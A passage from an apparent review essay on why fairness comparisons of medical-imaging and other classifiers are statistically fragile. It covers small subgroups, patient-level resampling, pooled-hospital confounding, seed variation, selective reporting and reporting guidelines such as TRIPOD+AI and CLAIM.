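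A simple correction is therefore to estimate the last term and subtract it. Take four groups of 200 sick patients with measured sensitivities of 77%, 79%, 81% and 83%. The gap is 6 points and the variance is 6.7 squared points. The average squared standard error is 8.0, so the corrected variance is negative, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero. These four scores therefore give no evidence of a difference between the groups.

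Confidence intervals need a second correction. Researchers often obtain them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the test set with replacement and recalculating the measure. Each new sample contains the noise of the original test set plus the noise of the redrawing, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with true scores from 10% to 90%. The 95% intervals contained the true variance in 15% of simulations without correction, 68% with a single correction and 95% with the double correction. When all groups were truly equal, the uncorrected and singly corrected intervals never contained the true variance.

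The correction can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict high incomes and compared its sensitivity across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, but the doubly corrected ones included it, so it is unclear whether the groups differ. The corrected variance doesn't show which group does worst, so it can only supplement the individual groups' scores.

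Measures of calibration have a similar fault. Ferrante and Echeveste warn that expected calibration error, a standard measure of how far predicted risks are from observed frequencies, rises steadily as the number of test patients falls. A model can therefore look badly calibrated for a minority group just because the group is small. Evaluating equal numbers from each group removes this distortion but discards data from the larger groups.

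### A test that resamples patients

Lotfinia and colleagues built a significance test based on the gap that chance alone would produce. They applied it to 133 models made from 13 public encoders, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Of these models, 117 detect findings on chest X-rays, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine encoders. The other 16 detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma. Each model has one decision threshold for all groups, set to detect 80% of the positive validation images.

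The test has five steps.

1. Calculate the measure, such as AUROC, for each group on the full test set. The observed gap is the highest value minus the lowest.
2. Draw patients from the test set with replacement until there are as many as before, keeping all of a patient's images together. Do this 1,000 times.
3. In each resample, subtract each group's value on the full test set from its new value. If group A moves from 82% to 84% and group B from 76% to 75%, the remainders are +2 and −1. Real differences between the groups drop out, and only noise is left.
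4. Take the highest remainder minus the lowest, here 3 points. The 1,000 results show how large a gap chance produces between equal groups.
5. The p-value is the share of these chance gaps that are at least as large as the observed gap, with 1 added to both counts so that it is never zero. A further correction allows for the number of models tested.

The results for race on the 117 chest X-ray models were as follows. All gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1.

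| Measure and test patients | Median gap | Median gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all hospitals pooled | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 |
| AUROC, MIMIC-CXR only | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| AUROC, CheXpert only | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |
| False positive rate, pooled | 0.210 | 0.030 | 117 |
| False positive rate, MIMIC-CXR only | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
| False positive rate, CheXpert only | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

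In MIMIC-CXR, the groups with the most and fewest false alarms typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, they differed by 6.

### What pooling hospitals adds

Pooling data can make a difference between hospitals appear as a difference between races. Of the Black patients in the test set, 75% came from MIMIC-CXR, which was collected at a Boston hospital, compared with 23% of the Asian patients. If a model had a false positive rate of 10% for everyone at the Boston hospital and 30% for everyone at Stanford, its pooled rate would be 15% for Black patients and about 25% for Asian patients, although neither hospital would have a racial gap. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each hospital separately. The same problem affects the external datasets that Yang and colleagues merged.

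Pooling is probably only part of the reason the 40 significant AUROC gaps disappeared. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was as large as in the pooled data (0.060 against 0.059), but the gap expected by chance rose because splitting the data left smaller groups. The MIMIC-CXR test set had only 325 Asian patients. Some of the 40 gaps may be real differences that the test could no longer detect within one hospital.

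The false positive gaps are much harder to explain away. They were significant in 88 of the 117 models even when Lotfinia and colleagues compared only X-rays from the same hospital, taken from the same direction, of patients in the same age band. Replacing the public encoders did not remove the gaps either. The median gap within hospitals was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and 0.093 for an encoder with random weights.

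AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so these models do separate sick from healthy patients less well in some age groups. AUROC also differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models at first, but none of these gaps remained when patients were compared within age bands. Patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those of people on Medicaid. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes only in PadChest, in eight of 54 models, and seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart.

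### Equal ranking, unequal errors

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group, while error rates depend on which patients score above the threshold. In this invented example, each group has five healthy and five sick patients, every score in group B is 10 points higher than its counterpart in group A, and the model flags everyone above 58.

| | Scores of healthy patients | Scores of sick patients | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
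|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 0.88 | 20% | 60% |
| Group B | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 0.88 | 40% | 80% |

In each group, a sick patient outscores a healthy one in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROCs are equal. But at the shared threshold, group A has fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Lowering A's threshold to 48 gives both groups the same error rates without retraining.

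Lotfinia and colleagues found signs of such shifts in real models. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Among patients under 40, the models typically gave false alarms on 13% of the X-rays of Hispanic patients without the finding and 28% of those of White patients. They detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Racial gaps in sensitivity were not significant within either hospital, but sensitivity is measured only on the images that show the finding, which are far fewer than those that don't.

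A benchmark that uses a single metric will give a misleading ranking of methods that correct a shift in one group's scores. A fairness method that only raises group A's scores by 10 points equalises every error rate in the example, but it leaves per-group AUROC unchanged, so a ranking by that metric gives it no credit. A ranking by the gap in false positive rates gives it full credit, even though a separate threshold for group A would have had the same effect. Comparing the method with ERM plus group-specific thresholds, as Cruz and Hardt did for tabular data, shows whether it does more than adjust thresholds. Reporting false positive rates without sensitivity can also misidentify the disadvantaged group, since group A has the lower false positive rate but more missed cases.

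### Patients, not images, are the unit

The MIMIC-CXR test set has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four each. If a model mistakes a patient's old scar for disease, it will probably do so in all four images, so the four images provide little more information than one. For 1,000 healthy images and a false positive rate of 20%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If those images come from 250 patients and each patient's four images are always right or wrong together, the true standard error is 2.5 points.

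To measure how often chance alone produces a significant gap, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among the patients 100 times, which removes any real connection between race and the model's errors. A sound test should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time, before any correction for multiple testing.

| Share of tests with p < 0.05 after shuffling | Resampling patients | Counting images |
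|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

When no racial gap in false positive rates exists, an auditor who treats images as independent would still report one about half the time. On the real labels, the gap expected by chance in false positive rates was 2.1 times as large when estimated by resampling patients as when estimated from image counts. For AUROC, it was only 1.2 times as large.

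### Nine published studies, tested again

Lotfinia and colleagues also examined 22 published studies that compare patient groups. Nine reported enough data for a simpler version of the test, which needs only the groups' scores and sizes. In these nine studies, 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant. Of the 21 from chest X-rays, 16 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images. For instance, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found an underdiagnosis gap of 12.2 points between groups defined by race and sex, while chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points after the adjustment.

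By contrast, only one of 34 gaps in AUROC was significant with the usual formula for the standard error, and none was with a more conservative one. The exception was the gap of 1.41 points between the sexes that Zong and colleagues measured for ERM on MIMIC-CXR. By the same calculation, a perfectly fair model would show a racial gap of 0.3 to 0.5 points on their test set by chance. SAM's racial gap of 0.12 points is smaller than that, so it partly reflects luck.

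The re-analysis also weakens Glocker and colleagues' conclusion that their CheXpert model really is worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. The racial gap of 0.02 in AUROC on the original test set was not significant. The gap in sensitivity was significant even after the adjustment, but the classification threshold could explain it.

One fairness method in the nine studies had an effect far too large to be explained by chance. Burlina and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs of people with lighter and darker skin, and tested them on 100 patients with the disease from each group. The baseline model had a sensitivity gap of 50 points between the groups, and one corrected model had a gap of 18. If a model were equally sensitive for both groups, samples of this size would still show an average gap of about 5.5 points by chance.

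### Room for real differences in AUROC

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real, so Lotfinia and colleagues report how large each gap had to be for a p-value below 0.05. For AUROC gaps by race, the median threshold was 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert, even before correction for multiple tests. In dermatology and eye images, it was between 0.074 and 0.097 for skin type, race and ethnicity. Most leads in fairness benchmark tables are much smaller than these thresholds.

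They also checked what the test can detect by adding random noise to the scores of one shuffled racial group. When the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time. The simpler test for published studies is even less sensitive. In simulations where one group's AUROC was 0.10 lower, the cautious version of this test typically detected the difference in 37% of cases. In one of the nine studies, a skin cancer model's AUROC differed by 0.15 between skin tones, and even that difference was not significant.

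All the models in the main study are simple classifiers trained on frozen features. Fine-tuning a whole network on one hospital's patients might produce differences in ranking that these classifiers cannot show. Only two hospitals, both in the United States, recorded race, and the 117 models share the same test patients, so their results are not independent. There is strong evidence that error rates at a shared threshold differ between racial groups, but only weak evidence that AUROC is the same across them.

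### Training the same model again

Resampling test patients does not capture chance variation from training. A random seed controls choices such as the order of a network's training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier work by Ganesh and colleagues, who traced substantial variation in group fairness metrics to this randomness.

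Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compared two sources of chance in speech recognition results, the training seed and the test sample. They fine-tuned the same model on 460 hours of speech with six seeds and measured its word error rate, the number of errors per 100 words spoken. The model performed worst for Black speakers, whose error rates spanned 4.7 points across the six runs. A bootstrap interval from a single run, the usual error bar, was only 1.8 points wide, so it missed most of the uncertainty.

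Ordinary validation did not reveal that the runs were unstable. The six runs differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on a separate collection of volunteers' recordings. When Ginjala and colleagues nearly quadrupled the test set for accents, the bootstrap interval for one fairness measure became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed.

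If a measure has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, two single runs of the same method will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, about 95% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues treat 2.77σ as the smallest difference worth interpreting, but stress that six runs give only a rough estimate of σ. The seed mattered much less with 960 hours of more varied speech. Even with 460 hours, changing how the model compressed audio mattered more than the seed for gender and age.

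Seeds seem to matter less in some other settings. When Lotfinia and colleagues retrained encoders with three seeds, the racial gap in false positive rates over all hospitals typically varied by 0.013, while the median gap for the public encoders was 0.210. Parikh and colleagues found seed variation as large as the differences between methods on only one dataset, which had 400 test rows.

Even modest variation between runs can decide a ranking when methods have similar scores. On the CelebA photographs, Tan and colleagues report an accuracy gap between the sexes of 6.76 points for ERM (standard deviation 0.34) and 6.31 points for GroupDRO (standard deviation 0.51), with five runs each. A t-test finds no significant difference between the two. Of the thirteen rival methods, only FIS differs significantly from ERM, and its gap is wider.

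Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets also adds variation. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applies each fairness method 20 times, with a new 70/30 split each time, and averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but the test sets overlap, so they are not 20 independent samples. If the whole dataset has 1,000 people, more splits still provide data on only those 1,000.

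### One student, five and a half points

Results can be identical across seeds and still be weak evidence about a small group. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six fairness corrections to a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. Only 42 of the 42,138 students in their test set are in the category "unknown gender", which combines non-binary students with those whose gender is missing from the records. When they ran one of the corrections with 20 seeds, the scores for this group were the same every time.

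Before any correction, the model recognised 12 of the 18 successful students in this group (66.7%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%). Three of the corrections raised this to 13 students (72.2%), so the apparent improvement of 5.5 points is one student. A fourth correction reached 100%, with a reported interval from 100% to 100%. A bootstrap always gives this interval when all 18 predictions are correct, because every resample contains only correct predictions. An exact calculation gives an interval from 81% to 100%.

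Small groups can still provide evidence of large differences. The original interval reaches only 88%, while the model recognised 93% of successful men. McConvey and colleagues can therefore show that the model serves this group worse, but they cannot determine which of two similar corrections would help it more.

### First place by luck

The same problem affects ordinary rankings by accuracy. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated the probability that a paper's top-ranked method is no better than the runner-up, using papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58% of them.

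This is unsurprising, because the median test set had 500 images and the median difference in accuracy was 0.01, or five images. If exactly one of two models is correct on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points. A one-point lead is then 0.7 standard errors, and the probability that the leading model is no better is about 24%, assuming that either model was equally likely to be better beforehand. With 4,000 images, the probability falls to about 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise conclude that supporting a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the median size.

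Papers rarely report how often models agree, so the estimates of agreement come from other data. The conclusions held across a range of plausible values. Chance affects worst-group comparisons more than these figures suggest, because a group contains only some of the test examples.

### Patients needed to detect three points

Suppose a fairness method raises the worst group's sensitivity from 80% to 83%. Both models face the same patients, so only those on whom exactly one model is right carry information about the difference. Call their share of the group's sick patients d, and the improvement δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, the number of sick patients needed in that group is approximately

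n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If the new model catches 6.5% of the sick patients that ERM misses and misses 3.5% that ERM catches, where both figures are shares of all the group's sick patients, then d is 10% and

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

The required number of patients is about 440 when d is 5% and about 1,740 when d is 20%. Detecting a difference of one point instead of three takes nine times as many patients. A benchmark that compares twelve methods with ERM needs a stricter significance level, which raises the requirement from 870 to about 1,530 patients if the 5% is divided equally among the comparisons. These are numbers of patients, not images, and they assume that the two models being compared are fixed. If the group's sensitivity also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, two runs of the same method can differ by 2.8 points, however many patients the test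 includes.

Detecting a three-point difference between two groups takes more, because the groups contain different patients and nothing cancels out. For sensitivities of 80% and 83%, the calculation is

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,630

sick patients in each group. Enlarging only the majority group helps up to a point, but the smaller one still needs about 1,400. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give guidance for groups of unequal size and for several other fairness metrics.

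Few audits have groups large enough to detect gaps reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, puts the chance of detecting a five-point gap at 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. The median group in its benchmark has 308 patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of model within clinical subgroups and finds that 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequate test.

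If a disease affects 10% of patients, a test set needs 8,700 people from a group to include 870 who are sick. If the group makes up 10% of the hospital's patients, the whole test set needs 87,000 people. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test set, one of the largest in fairness research, contains 552 Hispanic patients, including healthy ones.

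## What published papers do and what reporting rules ask

Readers can take a small test set or an untuned baseline into account only if the paper reports it, and many fairness papers leave such details out. Reporting guidelines for medical AI now cover most of these details, but they are designed for studies of a single model, not for rankings of fairness methods.

### Missing rules and missing code

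For MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues looked up how 17 earlier works (12 method papers and five benchmarks) chose their final models.

| How the work chose its final model | Number of works |
|---|---|
| No rule stated | 5 |
| Best test result for each metric | 1 |
| No single choice, only a trade-off between accuracy and fairness | 3 |
| Worst group's score on the validation set | 3 |
| Another validation measure, usually an overall one | 5 |

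These 17 works are not a random sample, and a paper that states no rule may still have one in its code, though not necessarily a sound one. According to the FairPrep audit, the code for one of the five, the comparison by Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, kept each fairness method's best result on the test set.

In a much larger count, *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments on tables of personal data, from 142 papers published up to 2021, and found source code for only 39% of them. Of the 262 experiments that predicted an outcome, 98 gave too little information to work out which features the model used, and for another 34 readers had to guess the features. For 41, readers could not work out what the model predicted. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found similar practices.

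In medical imaging, Xu and colleagues found 687 papers and kept 63 for their review. Their table of studies has no column for data splits, model selection or confidence intervals, so it doesn't show how many studies had faults in these areas. It does list fairness metrics, and only two entries, one of them MEDFAIR, include worst-group performance. Nearly all the others use differences or ratios between groups, which a method can improve just by doing worse on the better-served groups.

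Reviews of medical imaging in general give some idea of how studies split their data. In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (2021), which covers neural networks for cancer diagnosis, half of the studies documented two data partitions or fewer, although training, choosing and testing a model requires three. The scores in those studies may therefore come from data that was also used to choose the model, or even to train it.

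A newer review, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), scored studies of inflammation around dental implants against CLAIM, a checklist for imaging research. The studies met 73% of the items on average, but they all missed the ones that matter most. None tested its model on outside data, described the patients in each partition, registered the study or gave access to a protocol.

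*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, only three of them on fairness, and found mostly internal tests. This is weaker evidence because the published text still contains a note to check the search counts against the search log "before resubmission".

### One dataset name, many datasets

Papers that use the same dataset can include different groups of people. COMPAS, a popular fairness dataset, contains a commercial tool's risk scores for defendants in a Florida county and records their race in six categories. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers had handled race. One paper left the data unchanged, 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged groups. Most ended up with just two groups, and only the paper that left the data unchanged kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

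Papers sometimes use an attribute that the dataset doesn't record. Of 22 papers that used the German credit records, ten reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. This casts doubt on the gap between the sexes that Han and colleagues measured on those records.

Simson and colleagues tested whether such choices affect rankings, using a dataset of marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict who will open a deposit account. Nine papers had used the dataset, prepared in seven ways. The preparations differed in the version of the file, the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status), and the age cutoff between young and old. The researchers trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them by F1 score and by equalised-odds gap, averaging over ten random splits.

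Rankings by F1 had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04. The second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another. The rankings were also unstable when the researchers repeated the comparison with methods designed for fairness.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike. Chance may also have changed the fairness ranks, because the 13 models' gaps typically spanned only 0.10. Whatever the causes, "the fairest model on the bank data" means very little unless the paper describes how the data were prepared.

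### 61,440 models, each scored 28 ways

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to deal with this kind of hidden choice. The researcher lists the plausible options at each step of the analysis, runs every combination and reports all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted the method to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. Their task was to predict from US census survey data whether people on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute.

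They varied nine design choices, including which features to use, how to group ages and incomes, which of four model types to train and where to set the threshold. This gave 61,440 combinations. The equalised-odds gap, here the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, covered its full possible range, from 0 to 1. It barely correlated with F1 score (0.15), so many models with similar performance differed widely in fairness.

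The most influential choice, which papers rarely discuss, was whether to split the data so that the training and test sets have the same proportions of outcomes or racial groups. This choice accounted for 37.5% of the variance in the gap, and its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31%. The type of model had little effect on its own.

Next, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared either all nine racial categories or just White people with everyone else. They kept or dropped the groups that the design had excluded from training. They scored each model on the full test set or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations. For 94.5% of the models, the largest and smallest gaps across these evaluations differed by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of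 variation had a gap of 0.64 on the full test set with all groups, and zero under another evaluation.

Those swings are so large partly because some groups are tiny. The smallest category made up about 0.01% of the data, so one or two people can determine the gap between the best and worst of the nine categories. A comparison of men and women, with thousands of each, should vary far less. Not all 28 evaluations are defensible, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups. But a reader who sees only one of the 28 results cannot know the other 27.

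### Deliberate selection and ordinary omission

Someone who wants a model to look fair can search through such options on purpose. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare this to p-hacking, where researchers try analyses until one gives a significant result. They describe two kinds of fairness hacking, which are testing different attributes under one metric and trying different metrics for a fixed attribute.

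They demonstrated both on a US survey of medical spending, with a simple model that predicts how much people use healthcare. The survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. The Bonferroni correction, the standard one for testing many attributes, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which widens the confidence intervals. The table gives the racial differences in percentage points. The column for three attributes applies the same correction to a shorter list, such as race, sex and age.

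| Difference in | Estimate | Race alone | Three attributes | All 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −26.5 to 2.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −10.9 to −1.9 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Share predicted positive | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −12.6 to −4.2 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

The gap in error rate is statistically significant when researchers test three attributes but not when they test 134. A company could therefore hide the gap by adding irrelevant attributes and applying the standard correction for multiple tests. A strict correction guards against ordinary p-hacking because it makes significance harder to reach, but that helps a company that may want a non-significant result. The correction is a safeguard here only if the researchers fix the list of attributes before they see any results.

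Changing the metric is even easier. Of twelve metrics, eight pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against White people.

Meding and Hagendorff, like Simson and colleagues, showed that this can be done deliberately but did not measure how often it is. Much of what the surveys counted could result from a page limit, a borrowed preprocessing script, or a belief that naming a dataset describes it well enough, without any bad intent. The published code for FairCLIP and for Friedler and colleagues' benchmark selected models on test data, and its publication suggests that the teams were not trying to hide this. Meding and Hagendorff also do not accuse either side of hacking in the best-known dispute over metrics. The news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS tool of bias because Black defendants who did not reoffend got higher risk scores, and its maker replied that a given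 score meant about the same risk for both races. Both statements can be true when reoffending rates differ between the two groups.

The distinction matters for the remedy because a checklist helps an honest researcher who forgot to mention the selection rule, but does much less against someone who ran 28 evaluations and fully described only one of them.

### What the guidelines require

Two reporting guidelines apply most directly to these problems. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models, and the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) lists 44 for imaging studies. Panels of specialists voted on the items in both.

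| What researchers must report | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | Use of the data for development and evaluation, including any partition | Assignment to partitions, and whether these are separate by patient or only by image |
| Tuning and selection | All model-building steps, including tuning | Search range and strategy for hyperparameters; method and metric for choosing the final model |
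| Patient groups | Performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups; any fairness method and the reason for it | Demographics of each partition |
| Sample size | Justification, plus numbers of participants and outcomes in each analysis | Intended size of the test set |
| Protocol | Where to find it, or a statement that none exists | Reference to the full protocol or further technical details |
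| Code | Availability of the analysis code | Statement on the availability of software, model and data |

TRIPOD+AI explicitly covers performance by patient group, which none of CLAIM's item headings mentions. However, it has no separate item for the rule that picked the final model, as CLAIM does. A fairness paper that followed only one of the lists could omit one of these essential details.

Neither list has an item on whether the baseline had as many tuning attempts as the new method, or whether the same selection rule applied to both. These omissions make sense for a study of one model, but both factors can decide a ranking. CLAIM also recommends comparing a model with previously published ones, whose scores often come from different splits and tuning. Its advice to use established splits for public data is sensible in general, but would have led researchers to use DermaMNIST's leaky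 split.

Reporting also has limits. Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A team that picked its model on the test set and said so would therefore have reported its method properly, though readers could then discount the result.

STANDING Together, an international programme on health data, deals with an earlier stage. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, some for people who compile datasets and the rest for people who use them. They want developers to document their choices of data and model and to test how these affect performance across groups, particularly those with worse health. The recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. Because they concern data, they complement rules for comparing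 methods but cannot replace them.

Regulators are also paying more attention to subgroup results. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that acceptable performance in some subgroups may mask lower performance in others (quoted by Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025, in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*).

### Protocols like those of clinical trials

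In a clinical trial, investigators register the main outcome and planned analysis before they see results, so anyone can later compare the paper with the plan. Meding and Hagendorff recommend the same for fairness research. A protocol for comparing fairness methods would name the datasets, groups and metrics, the tuning budget for each method, the selection rule and the smallest difference that counts as an improvement. TRIPOD+AI does not require this, since researchers can satisfy it by stating that they had no protocol and did not register the study.

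Registering a protocol would be the best protection against choosing the metric after seeing the results, but it suits machine learning less well than medicine. Investigators register a trial before treating its patients, whereas anyone can download CheXpert and run the whole comparison before registering it. A registered protocol is therefore convincing only when the test data are new or somebody else holds the labels until the models are final.

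### Objections to stricter rules

Thorough evaluation can require a lot of computing. MEDFAIR took 6,800 GPU hours, and few university groups could run 61,440 models for every paper. But Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their combinations was enough to identify the most influential choices, though not to rank the minor ones. Most of what the surveys found missing would take only a sentence to report.

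Missing demographic data is a harder problem. Alderman and colleagues note that health datasets often record such data badly or not at all, and that people from underserved groups are more likely to have incomplete records. Of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined, none recorded religion and only three recorded disability or health conditions, and no paper used those conditions as a sensitive attribute. Privacy law is one reason these data are missing. Requiring results for every protected group would rule out most existing data, while requiring them only "where available" would steer researchers further towards sex and age. Alderman and colleagues treat missing information as a limitation in itself, which is a reasonable middle course.

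A third worry is that researchers would start optimizing for an official benchmark. Fairness research on chest X-rays is already close to this, since 12 of the 14 studies that Xu and colleagues list under chest X-rays used only MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection. When many teams share a test set, the top score depends partly on luck, as it does when one team tries many settings. If 100 teams each test one method once on the same 200 patients, and every method is truly 85% accurate, the best score will be about 91% if the methods' errors are independent, or 88% if they have a correlation of 0.8. When the field then cites the top scorer as the best method, it is selecting on the test set, even though no single team did so. Fresh test data would help more here than another rule.

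Finally, researchers can stop investigating too early once they have reported subgroup scores. Petersen and colleagues describe models that detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women, even when the training images came only from women. Experiments that cropped out the breasts did not explain the gap. In the CheXpert dataset, the models did better in women, but this gap disappeared when chest drains were equally common in both sexes in the test set. The models had apparently learned to recognise the drains, which are used to treat a collapsed lung. A paper could report scores for both sexes, with intervals, and satisfy every checklist item on subgroups while missing this cause. Subgroup scores are needed to reveal a gap, but researchers still have to investigate what causes it.

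### What a paper must state before its ranking can be trusted

| The paper states | A finding that shows why |
|---|---|
| How the test data differ from the training data | On simulated brain scans split at random, the only method that detected disease equally well in both groups had the lowest accuracy in both |
| Whether any patient or duplicate image is on both sides of the split, including pretraining | 91% of one study's chest X-ray test images were in an encoder's pretraining data |
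| Which rule chose the final model, for every method | GroupDRO beat ERM on HAM10000 under a common rule and lost under separate ones |
| How many settings each method had, including the baseline | Changing only the optimiser moved ERM's worst-group AUROC on HAM10000 by three points |
| How the researchers formed the groups and whom they left out | Across seven versions of the bank data, fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 |
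| Which attributes and metrics they fixed in advance | Twelve metrics disagreed about which race the medical-spending model disadvantaged |
| Each group's own score, not only the gap | In MEDFAIR's comparison on MIMIC-CXR, SAM had by far the smallest racial gap and the lowest worst-group AUROC |
| How many patients each group has, with intervals based on patients | Counting images instead produced a false racial gap in about half of all tests of false positive rates |
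| How many times they trained each model, and the spread | Six runs of one speech model differed by 4.7 points for Black speakers |
| Where to find the code | FairCLIP's code showed that it selected models on the test samples |
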